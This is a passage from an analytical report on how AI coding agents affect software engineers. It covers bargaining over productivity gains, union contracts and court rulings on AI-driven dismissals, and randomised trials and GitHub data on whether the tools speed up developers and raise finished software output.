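If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, engineers at firms with the best agents should still spend much of their time specifying and checking software, and better models should increase the amount of code much faster than the number of finished products. A firm whose releases rose as quickly as its code, without extra staff or more failures, would be strong evidence against their view. If the demand argument is right, total spending on software will rise as prices fall, and enough of that spending will go to engineers for their numbers to grow.

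Lower hiring at large firms that adopt AI would not be enough to refute the view. Most software engineers already work in-house at companies outside the software industry, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that share might grow. The view is also compatible with juniors losing some of their share of the jobs. As with the displacement view, the better test is total engineering employment, including the self-employed. Even that total could mislead for a few years if businesses cut labour first and develop new products later. But if software output kept growing quickly for a decade while the number of engineers fell, the view would be hard to defend.

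## The workers' case: who controls the tools and who takes the gains

If a coding agent saves an engineer a day a week, the engineer could get a shorter week, a pay rise, more work or a redundancy notice. Some critics think the important question is who chooses among these outcomes. Merchant (2026), in *They just formed the biggest tech worker union in the US*, quotes a University of California IT worker who thinks the benefits of AI often depend on "who gets to decide how it's used".

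Merchant argues in *Why office workers are turning against AI* (2026) that people like AI at work when they can choose when to use it and feel safe from replacement and surveillance. The evidence comes from reviews of employers on the website Glassdoor. Of those that mentioned AI, 81% were positive about it in 2019 but only 43% in 2026. Directors and more senior managers were the most positive, while 98% of insurance claims adjusters were negative.

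Software engineers also leaned positive, although most of them don't manage anyone. They may have more freedom than claims adjusters to decide how they use the tools, or the tools may work better for code. The reviews can't separate these explanations.

### Why engineers might hide a faster method

Suppose a team of ten engineers finds a way to save 20% of its time with an agent, so that eight people can do the work of ten. If the firm then cuts two posts at random, each engineer who shares the method has a 20% chance of losing their job. If that would cost them six months' pay, the expected cost of sharing is 1.2 months' pay. An engineer who keeps quiet loses no pay and frees up to eight hours of a 40-hour week.

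The firm could change this by sharing the gains. Cutting two posts saves it 24 months' pay a year. A bonus of 1.2 months' pay for each of the ten engineers would cost 12 months' pay, or half of the first year's saving. The bonus would probably have to be larger, because the engineers also give up their free time and most people dislike risking their jobs. Many engineers already own shares in their employer, but these are a very weak incentive here. If the two posts cost $400,000 a year, an engineer who owns 0.001% of the company gains $4 a year from the saving.

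A credible no-layoff promise would remove the risk. The firm would then need 25% more work to keep all ten people busy, or it could wait for two to leave. If the average firm in Raymond and Dillon's sample hired only to replace leavers, about a quarter of its technical staff left each year. At that rate, a team of ten would lose two people in about nine months. The promise would protect current employees, but the people the firm would otherwise have hired, often juniors, would not get jobs there.

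These calculations assume that the cuts are random and that the method stays secret unless the whole team shares it. But an engineer who reveals it first might look too valuable to dismiss, and the other nine would then each face a 22% chance of losing their jobs. Each engineer could gain by speaking first, even though the team does better if everyone keeps quiet, so the secret is hard to keep without pressure from colleagues.

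Industrial workers have long put that sort of pressure on each other. Roy's 1952 study, collected in *Un sociologue à l'usine*, describes a machine shop where he worked as an operative and the firm paid by the piece. On well-paid jobs, the workers kept to an unofficial ceiling because they expected management to cut the rate if they earned too much. On badly paid jobs, they slowed down because extra effort would not lift their pay above the guaranteed minimum.

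Economists call the first behaviour a response to the ratchet effect, in which good performance today leads to higher demands tomorrow. Holding back is hard to observe in real workplaces because an outsider doesn't know how much people could have produced. Cardella and Depew (2018), in *Output restriction and the ratchet effect*, therefore ran an experiment that paid people by the piece. They found strong evidence that people held back when the experimenters judged each person's output separately. Judging the group's output as a whole weakened the incentive to hold back, since one person's restraint made little difference, but people held back again once they could talk to each other.

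*Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, found that competition between employers almost eliminated this behaviour in an experiment. An engineer who is unusually good with agents may want to show it if another firm will pay for the skill. Engineers therefore have less reason to hide their methods than Roy's colleagues did, at least while they can easily change jobs. But the experiments tested the fear of tougher targets, and the fear of dismissal could have a stronger effect.

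### Four different objections

Fear of job loss was the most common complaint in the negative Glassdoor comments, but it accounted for only 20% of them. Another 14% were about being forced to use AI tools, and 10% were about the use of AI for surveillance or for communicating with staff. These figures cover all occupations, so the proportions among programmers may differ.

Some engineers object because they have to answer for code they didn't write and may not trust. Merchant points out that a manager is unlikely to face discipline for a mistake in an AI-written memo, while staff who are required to use AI remain responsible for their work. In Tech Policy Press' *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, the Google engineer Dan Freedman describes pressure to do more work and to do it with a tool that "doesn't work". Engineers would need time to check the code and the authority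 to reject it, which a no-layoff promise would not give them.

Even correct code can cause trouble if nobody understands it. *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) describes a student software team that, after seven or eight weeks, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. Nobody on the team could explain its design decisions. Margaret-Anne Storey, the researcher who taught the course, calls this gap between a system and its team's understanding of it "cognitive debt".

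Other engineers miss the craft. A junior engineer in San Francisco said he had become "basically a proxy to Claude Code", passing on his manager's instructions. He grieved that anyone could now have a skill he had spent years building. As agents improve, engineers should object less to the quality of AI-written code, but they will probably miss the craft more and worry more about losing their jobs.

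The objection to surveillance became prominent at Meta in spring 2026, when the company began recording US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and taking occasional snapshots of their screens, to train AI agents. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, the company's technology chief described in a memo a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Meta defended the recording by saying that such agents need real examples of how people use computers, according to News Times' *Meta faces pushback over tracking employee clicks and keystrokes for AI training* (2026).

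Employees responded with a *Petition against the Model Capability Initiative*, which demanded that Meta stop collecting the data for AI training and complained that managers had not produced a completed privacy review. Some UK staff began a union drive. One of them told Tech Policy Press that colleagues had accepted the risk of layoffs as a fair exchange for high pay, but did not accept being monitored and used to train models as well.

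Recording also weakens workers' bargaining position. The team of ten could ask for a bonus or a promise because it knew something the firm didn't. If the firm can learn the method from recordings, it no longer has to offer anything. The firm can also keep using a worker's knowledge after the worker leaves. eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) mentions a company in Shandong that reportedly used an AI replica of a former employee to keep doing his tasks.

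### Who keeps the savings

Owners have to share the savings with customers and AI vendors. In July 2026, the German software company SAP stopped almost all hiring and internal travel to pay for its use of AI, according to *SAP erwägt Abbau von mindestens 10.000 Stellen* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Srinivasa Desikan argues that, among engineers, the gains go mainly to senior people in rich countries. Simon Willison, a programmer with 25 years of experience, chooses his own projects and hours, so he can decide how to use the time his agents save, although he finds running four at once exhausting. A junior with a manager and a deadline usually can't choose how to use that time. Engineers who maintain existing software, like juniors, do work that is easy to hand to an agent.

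Engineers in cities such as Bangalore face a further problem, because foreign firms hired many of them to write code cheaply. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year in San Francisco and $40,000 in Bangalore, an agent that costs $20,000 in either place adds 10% to the cost in San Francisco and 50% in Bangalore. The agent therefore has to raise output by a much larger percentage in Bangalore to pay for itself. But an engineer with an agent still costs less than a third as much in Bangalore as in San Francisco. If both engineers can do the same work, firms might move more of it to India.

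Srinivasa Desikan's evidence cannot show which effect is larger. It comes from engineers' own writing, conversations with people in the industry, and over four million posts and comments on Hacker News and Reddit. Hacker News attracts many founders and senior engineers, so it provides the least evidence about the people who may be losing most. Measuring their losses would require pay and employment data from the offshore firms.

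### What workers have won by bargaining

US unions have won some control over AI, but few programmers belong to one. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that unions represent 4.4% of workers in computer occupations.

Several of the agreements that cover software workers are at Microsoft's video game companies. Some require notice when AI affects members' work, according to the Communications Workers of America (CWA). At ZeniMax, Microsoft must also negotiate before it introduces new AI tools. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Blizzard developers ratify first union contract with Microsoft*, nearly 1,900 workers at Blizzard have a similar right over material changes involving AI, along with new terms on layoffs and severance. A right to negotiate lets workers ask for a no-layoff promise but doesn't guarantee that they will get one.

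In 2024 the journalists' union at Mashable, Lifehacker and PC Mag negotiated a tentative contract that barred layoffs and base pay cuts resulting from the publications' use of generative AI, according to Nieman Lab. Such a ban would be much more valuable to the team of ten than notice. But a publisher could still blame a cut on falling advertising, and the union would then have to show that AI was the cause.

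Limits on surveillance may be easier to write into a contract, since a firm either records keystrokes or doesn't. In 2024, about 25 writers, design analysts and other staff who worked on Google's help pages for the contractor Accenture won a ban on keystroke monitoring. Fortune's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024) also reports that managers must consider a committee's views when they choose software tools.

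In May 2026, 2,100 IT staff at the University of California, the largest new group, voted to join a union, bringing its IT unit to 8,400 people. CWA lists layoff protection and control over AI among the workers' main aims, but they have yet to show what they can win.

In Germany, works councils, elected bodies that represent a firm's employees, can negotiate binding agreements, but the protection can be uncertain, as it is at SAP. The company was reportedly considering at least 10,000 job cuts in November 2026, about 9% of its workforce, with product development among the main targets. Bloomberg reported that the works council had secured a job guarantee until 2028. The German technology site heise said this was wrong and that the existing agreement would expire at the end of 2026. The union IG Metall said the new agreement mostly set severance payments and did not expressly rule out compulsory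 redundancies. SAP had not confirmed the cuts, but *SAP gibt keine Jobgarantie bei KI-Transformation* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Christian Klein, would not guarantee that employees' present roles would survive.

### What the law adds

French employers with at least 50 staff must consult their works council before introducing new technology. The council's opinion is advisory, but the employer has to wait for it. In the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026*, a judge made the software company CS Group suspend two AI tools for managing staff skills. The company argued that its old software already used AI. The judge agreed, but found that the new tools would cover all employees instead of two business units, and that managers would use the data in annual reviews. The penalty for disobeying was €500 a day for each of two orders, for at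 most 90 days, which made the maximum €90,000 in total.

Courts have disagreed about general AI assistants. A Paris court ruled in February 2026 that an employer did not have to consult its works council about Microsoft's Copilot 365, a chatbot for office work, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*. In May the Paris Court of Appeal suspended AI tools at a media company until it had consulted its works council. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) explains that the court defined new technology as anything new to the firm, even if competitors already used it. Coding agents that change how engineers spend their day would probably count as new technology.

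Laws on dismissal matter more to someone who has already lost their job. Four cases from three countries were decided on different grounds. Taylor Wessing (2026) describes the Beijing case, the Tribunale di Roma (2025) decided the Italian one, and Information Age's *Worker on $155k wins unfair dismissal over AI* (2026) reports the Australian one.

| Place | Worker | Result | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
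| Beijing | Map data collector | Dismissal unlawful | The firm chose to adopt AI and should bear the foreseeable risk |
| Hangzhou | Supervisor checking AI output | Dismissal unlawful | AI replacement was not a "major change" in circumstances, and the alternative job paid 40% less |
| Sydney | Contracts administrator | Dismissal unfair | The firm decided before consulting and ignored a suitable vacancy |
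| Rome | Graphic designer | Dismissal lawful | The firm was in financial crisis and had no suitable post |

The Chinese rulings come closest to barring firms from dismissing someone just because AI can do their job. But Taylor Wessing notes that Chinese law still allows departures by mutual agreement and redundancies after major technological innovation. The rulings therefore make replacement slower and more expensive without banning it. The Australian worker received just under A$18,000, or about six weeks' pay. In Rome, a manager had taken over the designer's tasks with some help from AI, but the court based its decision on the company's finances. The case therefore only weakly supports the idea that AI alone justifies dismissal.

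Workers in the US have struggled to prove that AI played any part in their dismissal. In July 2026 a federal judge declined to block 26 disputed terminations at Meta, where employees alleged that discriminatory AI had selected them for dismissal. He said the workers "were not in the rooms", according to The News International's *Can you prove AI fired you?* (2026). California now requires human oversight of dismissals, according to Employment Law & Settlement Agreement Solicitors' *AI Disciplinary Decisions* (2026). This rule helps people whom software selects for dismissal, but probably not those whose managers decide that software can do their work.

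### Would resisting cost more jobs?

Employers reply that a firm that adopts AI slowly will lose customers to faster competitors, and that its workers will lose their jobs anyway. SAP, for example, has made its money for over 50 years by automating other companies' work, and AI now puts that business under pressure, according to Industriemagazin's *SAP im Umbruch*.

Whether the reply is right depends on how much business a slow firm would lose. If the team of ten rejects the new method, its firm still needs at least eight engineers unless it loses more than 20% of its work. If engineers' pay makes up half of the firm's costs, a competitor that adopts the method can charge 10% less. Resisting would then eliminate more jobs than the two cuts only if the firm lost more than 2% of its business for every 1% difference in price.

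That is plausible for a company selling software that customers can easily replace, but less so for the in-house teams where most software engineers work, such as a bank's, because their employer is their only customer. The Dutch firms that automated grew faster, but this isn't conclusive, because healthy firms can afford to invest more and some of the growth may have come at competitors' expense.

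The reply is also aimed at workers who want to delay the tools, but many of the demands are about the terms on which firms introduce them. A firm can adopt an agent immediately and still promise not to lay anyone off for a year. It may even gain more from the agent if engineers stop hiding what they have learned. A permanent promise is riskier, because if the firm never finds more work, it will keep paying ten people for work that a competitor does with eight.

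Avoiding compulsory layoffs can be expensive too. When SAP cut about 10,000 posts in its 2024 restructuring, it relied mainly on voluntary departures and retraining, which cost about €3 billion, or €300,000 per post. It has since added about 15,000 jobs, according to Cornelißen. A profitable software company could afford to spend that much per post, but a small firm losing customers probably couldn't.

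## Whether the tools make developers faster

The arguments about jobs mostly assume that AI coding tools save engineers a lot of time. Comparing engineers who use AI with those who don't is a poor way to check this, because keen users may have been faster to begin with. Randomised experiments avoid this problem by using chance to decide who may use the tool, or on which tasks. Their results usually come with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fits the data. If the interval includes zero, the experiment can't rule out that the tool made no difference.

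"20% faster" can also mean either 20% less time per task or 20% more work per hour. An engineer who needs 20% less time per task gets 25% more done per hour (1/0.8 = 1.25), and one who needs half the time gets twice as much done. Most experiments measure time per task, but a firm deciding how many people it needs cares about work per hour.

### Autocomplete, 2022–2024

The first well-known experiment produced the largest effect. In May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues had 95 freelancers write a simple web server in JavaScript (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot. Timing ended when the code passed 12 automatic tests, and pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The 35 people who finished in each group averaged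 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a saving of 55.8% (confidence interval 21% to 89%).

The task was close to ideal for the tool because it was small and self-contained, participants could see the tests, and they did not have to understand a large existing program or satisfy a reviewer. Most participants were freelancers in India and Pakistan with low incomes by US standards, so the result may not apply to engineers at large firms. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot.

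*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a summer 2024 trial at Google that was closer to everyday work. The researchers asked 96 of the company's engineers to build a service that logs messages, starting from ten files of unfamiliar code. Half could use AI features that completed code, adapted pasted code to its surroundings and made edits on request. Engineers with AI took an average of 96 minutes, compared with 114 for the others.

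Those averages are sensitive to a few very slow people. The AI group also happened to include more engineers who code for at least five hours a day, and they tended to be quicker anyway. After adjusting for coding hours and seniority, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time taken by about 21%. The interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so it just includes zero.

In the largest experiments, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company each gave a code-completion assistant to a random selection of developers doing their normal work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pools the results for 4,867 developers and finds that those who used the assistant completed 26.08% more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Results varied between the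 companies, and each experiment was imprecise on its own. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it.

A "task" here was a pull request. Counting pull requests measures activity rather than finished work, so the 26% could overstate the gain. Still, it is very close to Google's result, since 21% less time per task means 27% more work per hour. The confidence intervals are wide, so some of the agreement is probably luck.

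The experiments are decent evidence that autocomplete sped up ordinary coding, though by much less than the famous 55.8%. All the tools they tested are now out of date, and most professional developers had moved to agents by mid-2026.

### METR's first trial: slower with AI

The research group METR designed its 2025 trial to study real work without relying on counts of pull requests. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions.

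Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none; otherwise, they could not use generative AI at all. They recorded their screens, submitted a pull request, made the changes reviewers requested and reported their total time. Because they defined each task before the coin flip, AI could not raise the measured output merely by changing how they divided the work.

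The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, but the 19% estimate is adjusted because random assignment put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

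The developers did not notice that the tools had slowed them down. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, their forecasts implied 76 minutes with it. After the trial they thought it had taken 80 minutes, but it had actually taken 119. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting 61 minutes and machine-learning researchers 62.

The developers misjudged how AI would affect the time their tasks took, even though they could tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

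Screen recordings of 74 tasks give some idea of where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and checking and cleaning up its work took 9% of their time.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found some evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. They warn that the sample is too small to say much about any one of them.

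Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This weakens the popular objection that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. A better objection is that the setting was unusually hard for AI. Few employees know their code as well as these developers did, and the trial is compatible with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code. It also measured tools that are almost two years old. The finding that has held up best is the gap of almost 40 percentage points between the effect people believed the tools had and the measured effect.

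### The follow-up: probably faster, by an unknown amount

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results but calls them an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

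When AI was allowed, the time per task changed by −18% for returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for new developers (interval −15% to +9%). The minus signs, which are easy to misread, mean that people were faster with AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, describes the returning developers' result as essentially unchanged from the first trial, but it went from 19% slower to 18% faster.

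The experiments are easier to compare if all the results refer to the amount of work done in the same time:

| Experiment | Tools | Reported result | Change in work done in the same time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | Copilot autocomplete | 56% less time | +126% (+27% to about +800%) |
| Google, 2024 | Autocomplete and requested edits | 21% less time | +27% (−3% to +67%) |
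| Three companies | Autocomplete | 26% more tasks | +26% (+6% to +46%) |
| METR, early 2025 | Mostly Cursor | 19% more time | −16% (−28% to −2%) |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | Any, including agents | 18% less time | +22% (−8% to +61%) |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | Any, including agents | 4% less time | +4% (−8% to +18%) |

Both late-2025 results are consistent with the tools having no effect on developers' speed. The improvement among returning developers is also uncertain, because the two trials' intervals overlap slightly and only 10 of the original 16 developers took part again.

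The bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More refused to join the trial, because a coin flip would have barred them from using AI on about half of their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who joined, METR found that 30–50% were not submitting some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours by hand but that an agent could finish in two.

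Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 15.2, a saving of 24%. If the developer keeps the two tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of only 10%. A trial also underestimates the saving if the developers who gain most from AI don't take part.

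Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, working without AI would look faster than it is, and the study would understate the gain from AI even more. Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken, and some developers said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI.

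METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that AI tools likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The size of any underestimate depends on work that nobody measured. If we guess that the missing work made up a third of the new developers' total and that agents halved the time it took, their 4% saving would become 19%. METR thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

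The argument that the bias runs downwards assumes that developers hold back the tasks where AI saves the most time, but the first trial showed that developers can be quite wrong about how much time AI saves. They might also refuse to work without AI because it makes the work less tiring, as some participants in the first trial reported, so their refusal is weaker evidence of speed than it looks. METR's conclusion is still the more likely one, since a developer who expects to save 18 hours on a task is probably saving some time.

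### How far to trust what developers report

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals because nobody has to give up AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents' answers to questions about the value of their work had lower medians, between 1.4 and 2 times.

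The distinction between speed and value matters because people take on different work once they have AI. Suppose an engineer spends seven hours on normal work and one hour getting an agent to build a dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. The day's work would have taken 17 hours without AI, so the engineer might report a speed-up of 2.1 times. But if the dashboard is only worth as much as two hours of normal work, the day's value has risen by a factor of 1.1. The firm would never have paid someone to build the dashboard by hand, so having it doesn't let the firm cut staff. Value is therefore the better guide to how much labour a firm needs.

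Even the value figures are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between what developers believed and what was measured, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

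A threefold speed-up means 67% less time per task, a much larger saving than even the favourable end of the follow-up trial's intervals. The survey came later and covered different people, so some of the difference may be real. But respondents also put the increase in the value of their work at 1.3 times for March 2025, the middle of the trial in which experienced developers were slower with AI.

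Subtracting 40 percentage points from self-reports wouldn't correct them, because people don't always overestimate. In the 2022 Copilot experiment, participants who used the tool guessed that it made them 35% more productive, well below the measured effect. Those without Copilot gave the same average answer after watching a one-minute video about it. In METR's first trial, developers' estimates of the time saved only fell from 24% to 20% after a few months of experience. In both cases, people's estimates after using the tool were about what they would have guessed without using it.

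Surveys inside firms have the same weakness. *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026) describes a five-month evaluation of Claude Code in which 500 participants received six surveys each and returned 405 of a possible 3,000 responses. Reported gains were about the same for junior and senior engineers, and for routine and complex tasks. Other studies tend to find smaller gains on more complex tasks, so these similar answers may reflect a general impression of the tool.

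*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers and counted the direction of each reported effect on productivity. Of the results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. Some questionnaires can hardly record a loss, because a person who disagrees that AI improves their productivity might mean that it makes no difference or that it makes them slower.

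Self-reports are more useful for following a trend. In METR's survey, the median reported gain in value rose from 1.3 times for March 2025 to 2 times for March 2026, and respondents expected 2.5 times for March 2027. If people exaggerate by a similar amount each year, the direction is still informative. It also matches the change between METR's two trials. But respondents gave all three answers at once, knowing the tools had improved, so asking the same people again each year would be more convincing.

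### Who gains, and on what work

Junior developers seem to benefit more than senior ones. Wittig and colleagues find this pattern in several studies, while the results for seniors include smaller gains, no gains and losses. In Google's trial, however, senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more, though the difference was far from statistically significant.

Juniors may gain little, though, when they still have to learn something. Anthropic ran a randomised trial with 52 software engineers who were learning a new Python library. According to PPC Land, those with AI finished only marginally faster and averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. For someone who will need the library again, the small time saving isn't worth the weaker understanding, which speed on a single task doesn't capture.

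Faster work could also produce code that is harder for the next developer to change. Borg and colleagues (2025) tested this in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a web application, with or without AI, and new participants then extended the resulting code without AI. The second group's work did not differ significantly between code written with AI and code written without it. The result is reassuring for small additions made with the assistants of the time, but an application that agents have been changing for a year might be harder to work on.

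The effect on speed also depends on the type of work. *Vibe Coding* argues that AI does best where a test or other automatic check shows whether the result is right. Robotics engineers may have fewer such checks. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a two-day industrial case study, engineers did not benefit from an agent, although earlier work had shown that a language model could perform key steps of their tasks. The engineers learned a lot over the two days, so a longer study might have had a different result.

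### Trials of newer agents

Since developers won't work without AI, METR has started comparing one model with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November in which everyone had eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model (training it further). Participants were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

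Everybody in the pilot did the same task, so nobody could hold back the work that suited AI best. But nobody worked without AI, so the 1.8 is a gain over Opus 4.6, another strong model. If people using Opus 4.6 were at least as fast as they would have been by hand, then Fable 5 made people at least 1.8 times as fast as working by hand. That is far more than any of METR's earlier trials found, but the task was to speed up a script, and an agent can measure and improve running time on its own. Gains would probably be smaller on a vaguely specified feature in an old payroll system.

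Outsiders can check less about engineers at the AI companies, who have the newest tools. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI speeds up research as a whole. METR had unusual access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

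In the Claude Code evaluation, code-related tasks made up only 30–40% of project time, which limits how much time faster coding can save. If agents cut the time for those tasks by 18% and changed nothing else, the project would take only 5–7% less time. If engineers really worked three times as fast on those tasks, it would take 20–27% less. Time saved on coding may also go into other stages of the work. Across 718 firms, Chen and Stratton find that gains in coding productivity only partly result in more software.

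## Whether faster coding produces more finished software

In two large studies, one following individual developers on GitHub and the other following whole firms, AI tools increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software.

### From commits to releases

Demirer and colleagues tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers who had started using AI coding tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. A comparison within the same year would have been unreliable because developers who didn't appear to use AI might have been using it privately.

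The figures below compare each developer's output with that person's own average before adoption. They cover weeks 21–30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting had faded.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agent beside the developer | Unattended agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
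| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No estimate |

The paper's main results come from adding the effects together. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers also have an agent working alongside them, and 180% with all three generations of tools. The number of projects a developer works on rises by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

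The 180% rise in commits includes unattended agents but the 30% rise in releases doesn't, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't estimate releases for these agents because the agents can't release software themselves. Without them, commits rise by 145%, which is still far more than the 30% for releases.

The release result is also the least certain. Most developers had published no releases in the weeks before they adopted a tool, so the calculation excludes them. Among the rest, Claude Code users released 29% more, while the estimated changes for GitHub's in-editor agent and Codex were close to zero. The tools may have different effects, or Claude Code may have attracted different developers.

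The rise in commits partly reflects large percentage gains among people who rarely code. Demirer and colleagues average the percentage changes, so an increase from one commit a month to three counts for more than an increase from 80 to 130. When working alongside an agent, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. The average increase was 109%, but weighting each quarter of developers by its earlier commits gives a rise in total commits of about 70%. The total is more relevant to a firm, which cares about its engineers' combined output.

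Developers may also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check this, the researchers looked at Docker, a tool without AI that packages software so it runs the same way on different machines. Developers who adopted it made about 23% more commits in the long run. Even if busy periods caused that entire increase, they would account for only a small part of the 109%.

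The data cover only public code, which is a more serious limitation. In November 2025, public activity revealed only 24% of the people who used GitHub's unattended agent, though for those people it captured 73% of their use. The results therefore probably describe developers who work in public quite well, but they are weak evidence about corporate engineers who never work in public.

The numbers may also have changed. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, says a later version covers over 500,000 developers and reports rises of 240% for commits, 80% for projects and 30% for releases. If these figures are right, releases have risen much less than commits.

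### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also examined app marketplaces. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month between 2023 and early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. On Google Play, the number of new apps had been declining for years but recovered from 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no such acceleration.

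The researchers found no increase in the total use of each month's new apps, which they measured by downloads in the first three months or, for Apple, by ratings. The share of new iPhone apps that failed to get ten ratings in their first three months rose from 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the additional apps don't reach users. They also rule out any benefit from people switching to apps that suited them better, but that seems too strong. If the number of new iPhone apps doubled while the share that got ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number that got ten ratings still rose by a third. People could be spending the same amount of time on apps that suit them better.

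App stores are also a poor guide to the software that most engineers work on, because they leave out valuable software that nobody downloads, such as a bank's payment system.

### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of weak links, in which the steps that AI doesn't speed up hold back the whole process. Each step combines the output of the previous step with human effort:

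Y = (θX^ρ + (1 − θ)H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the step's output, X is what arrives from the previous step, and H is the human effort available. All three equal 1 before AI. θ is the weight on X, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. If σ is 0, the inputs are used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is above 1, a lot of code can mostly make up for a shortage of people to check it.

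The researchers estimate that σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With equal weights, which are only illustrative, the formula becomes:

Y = (0.5X^−3 + 0.5H^−3)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles X and human effort (H) stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even if X becomes unlimited, output rises by only 26%, because the people at this step have limited capacity. Increasing their capacity helps more. If X doubles and H also grows by 20%, output rises by 42% instead of 21%.

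The weights that best fit the data are 0.75 on the previous step's output and 0.25 on human effort. Doubling one step's output then raises the next step's output by 43%, and making it unlimited raises the next step's output by 59%. But the model has five steps between a line of code and a release, and the gain shrinks at each one, so unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.5%.

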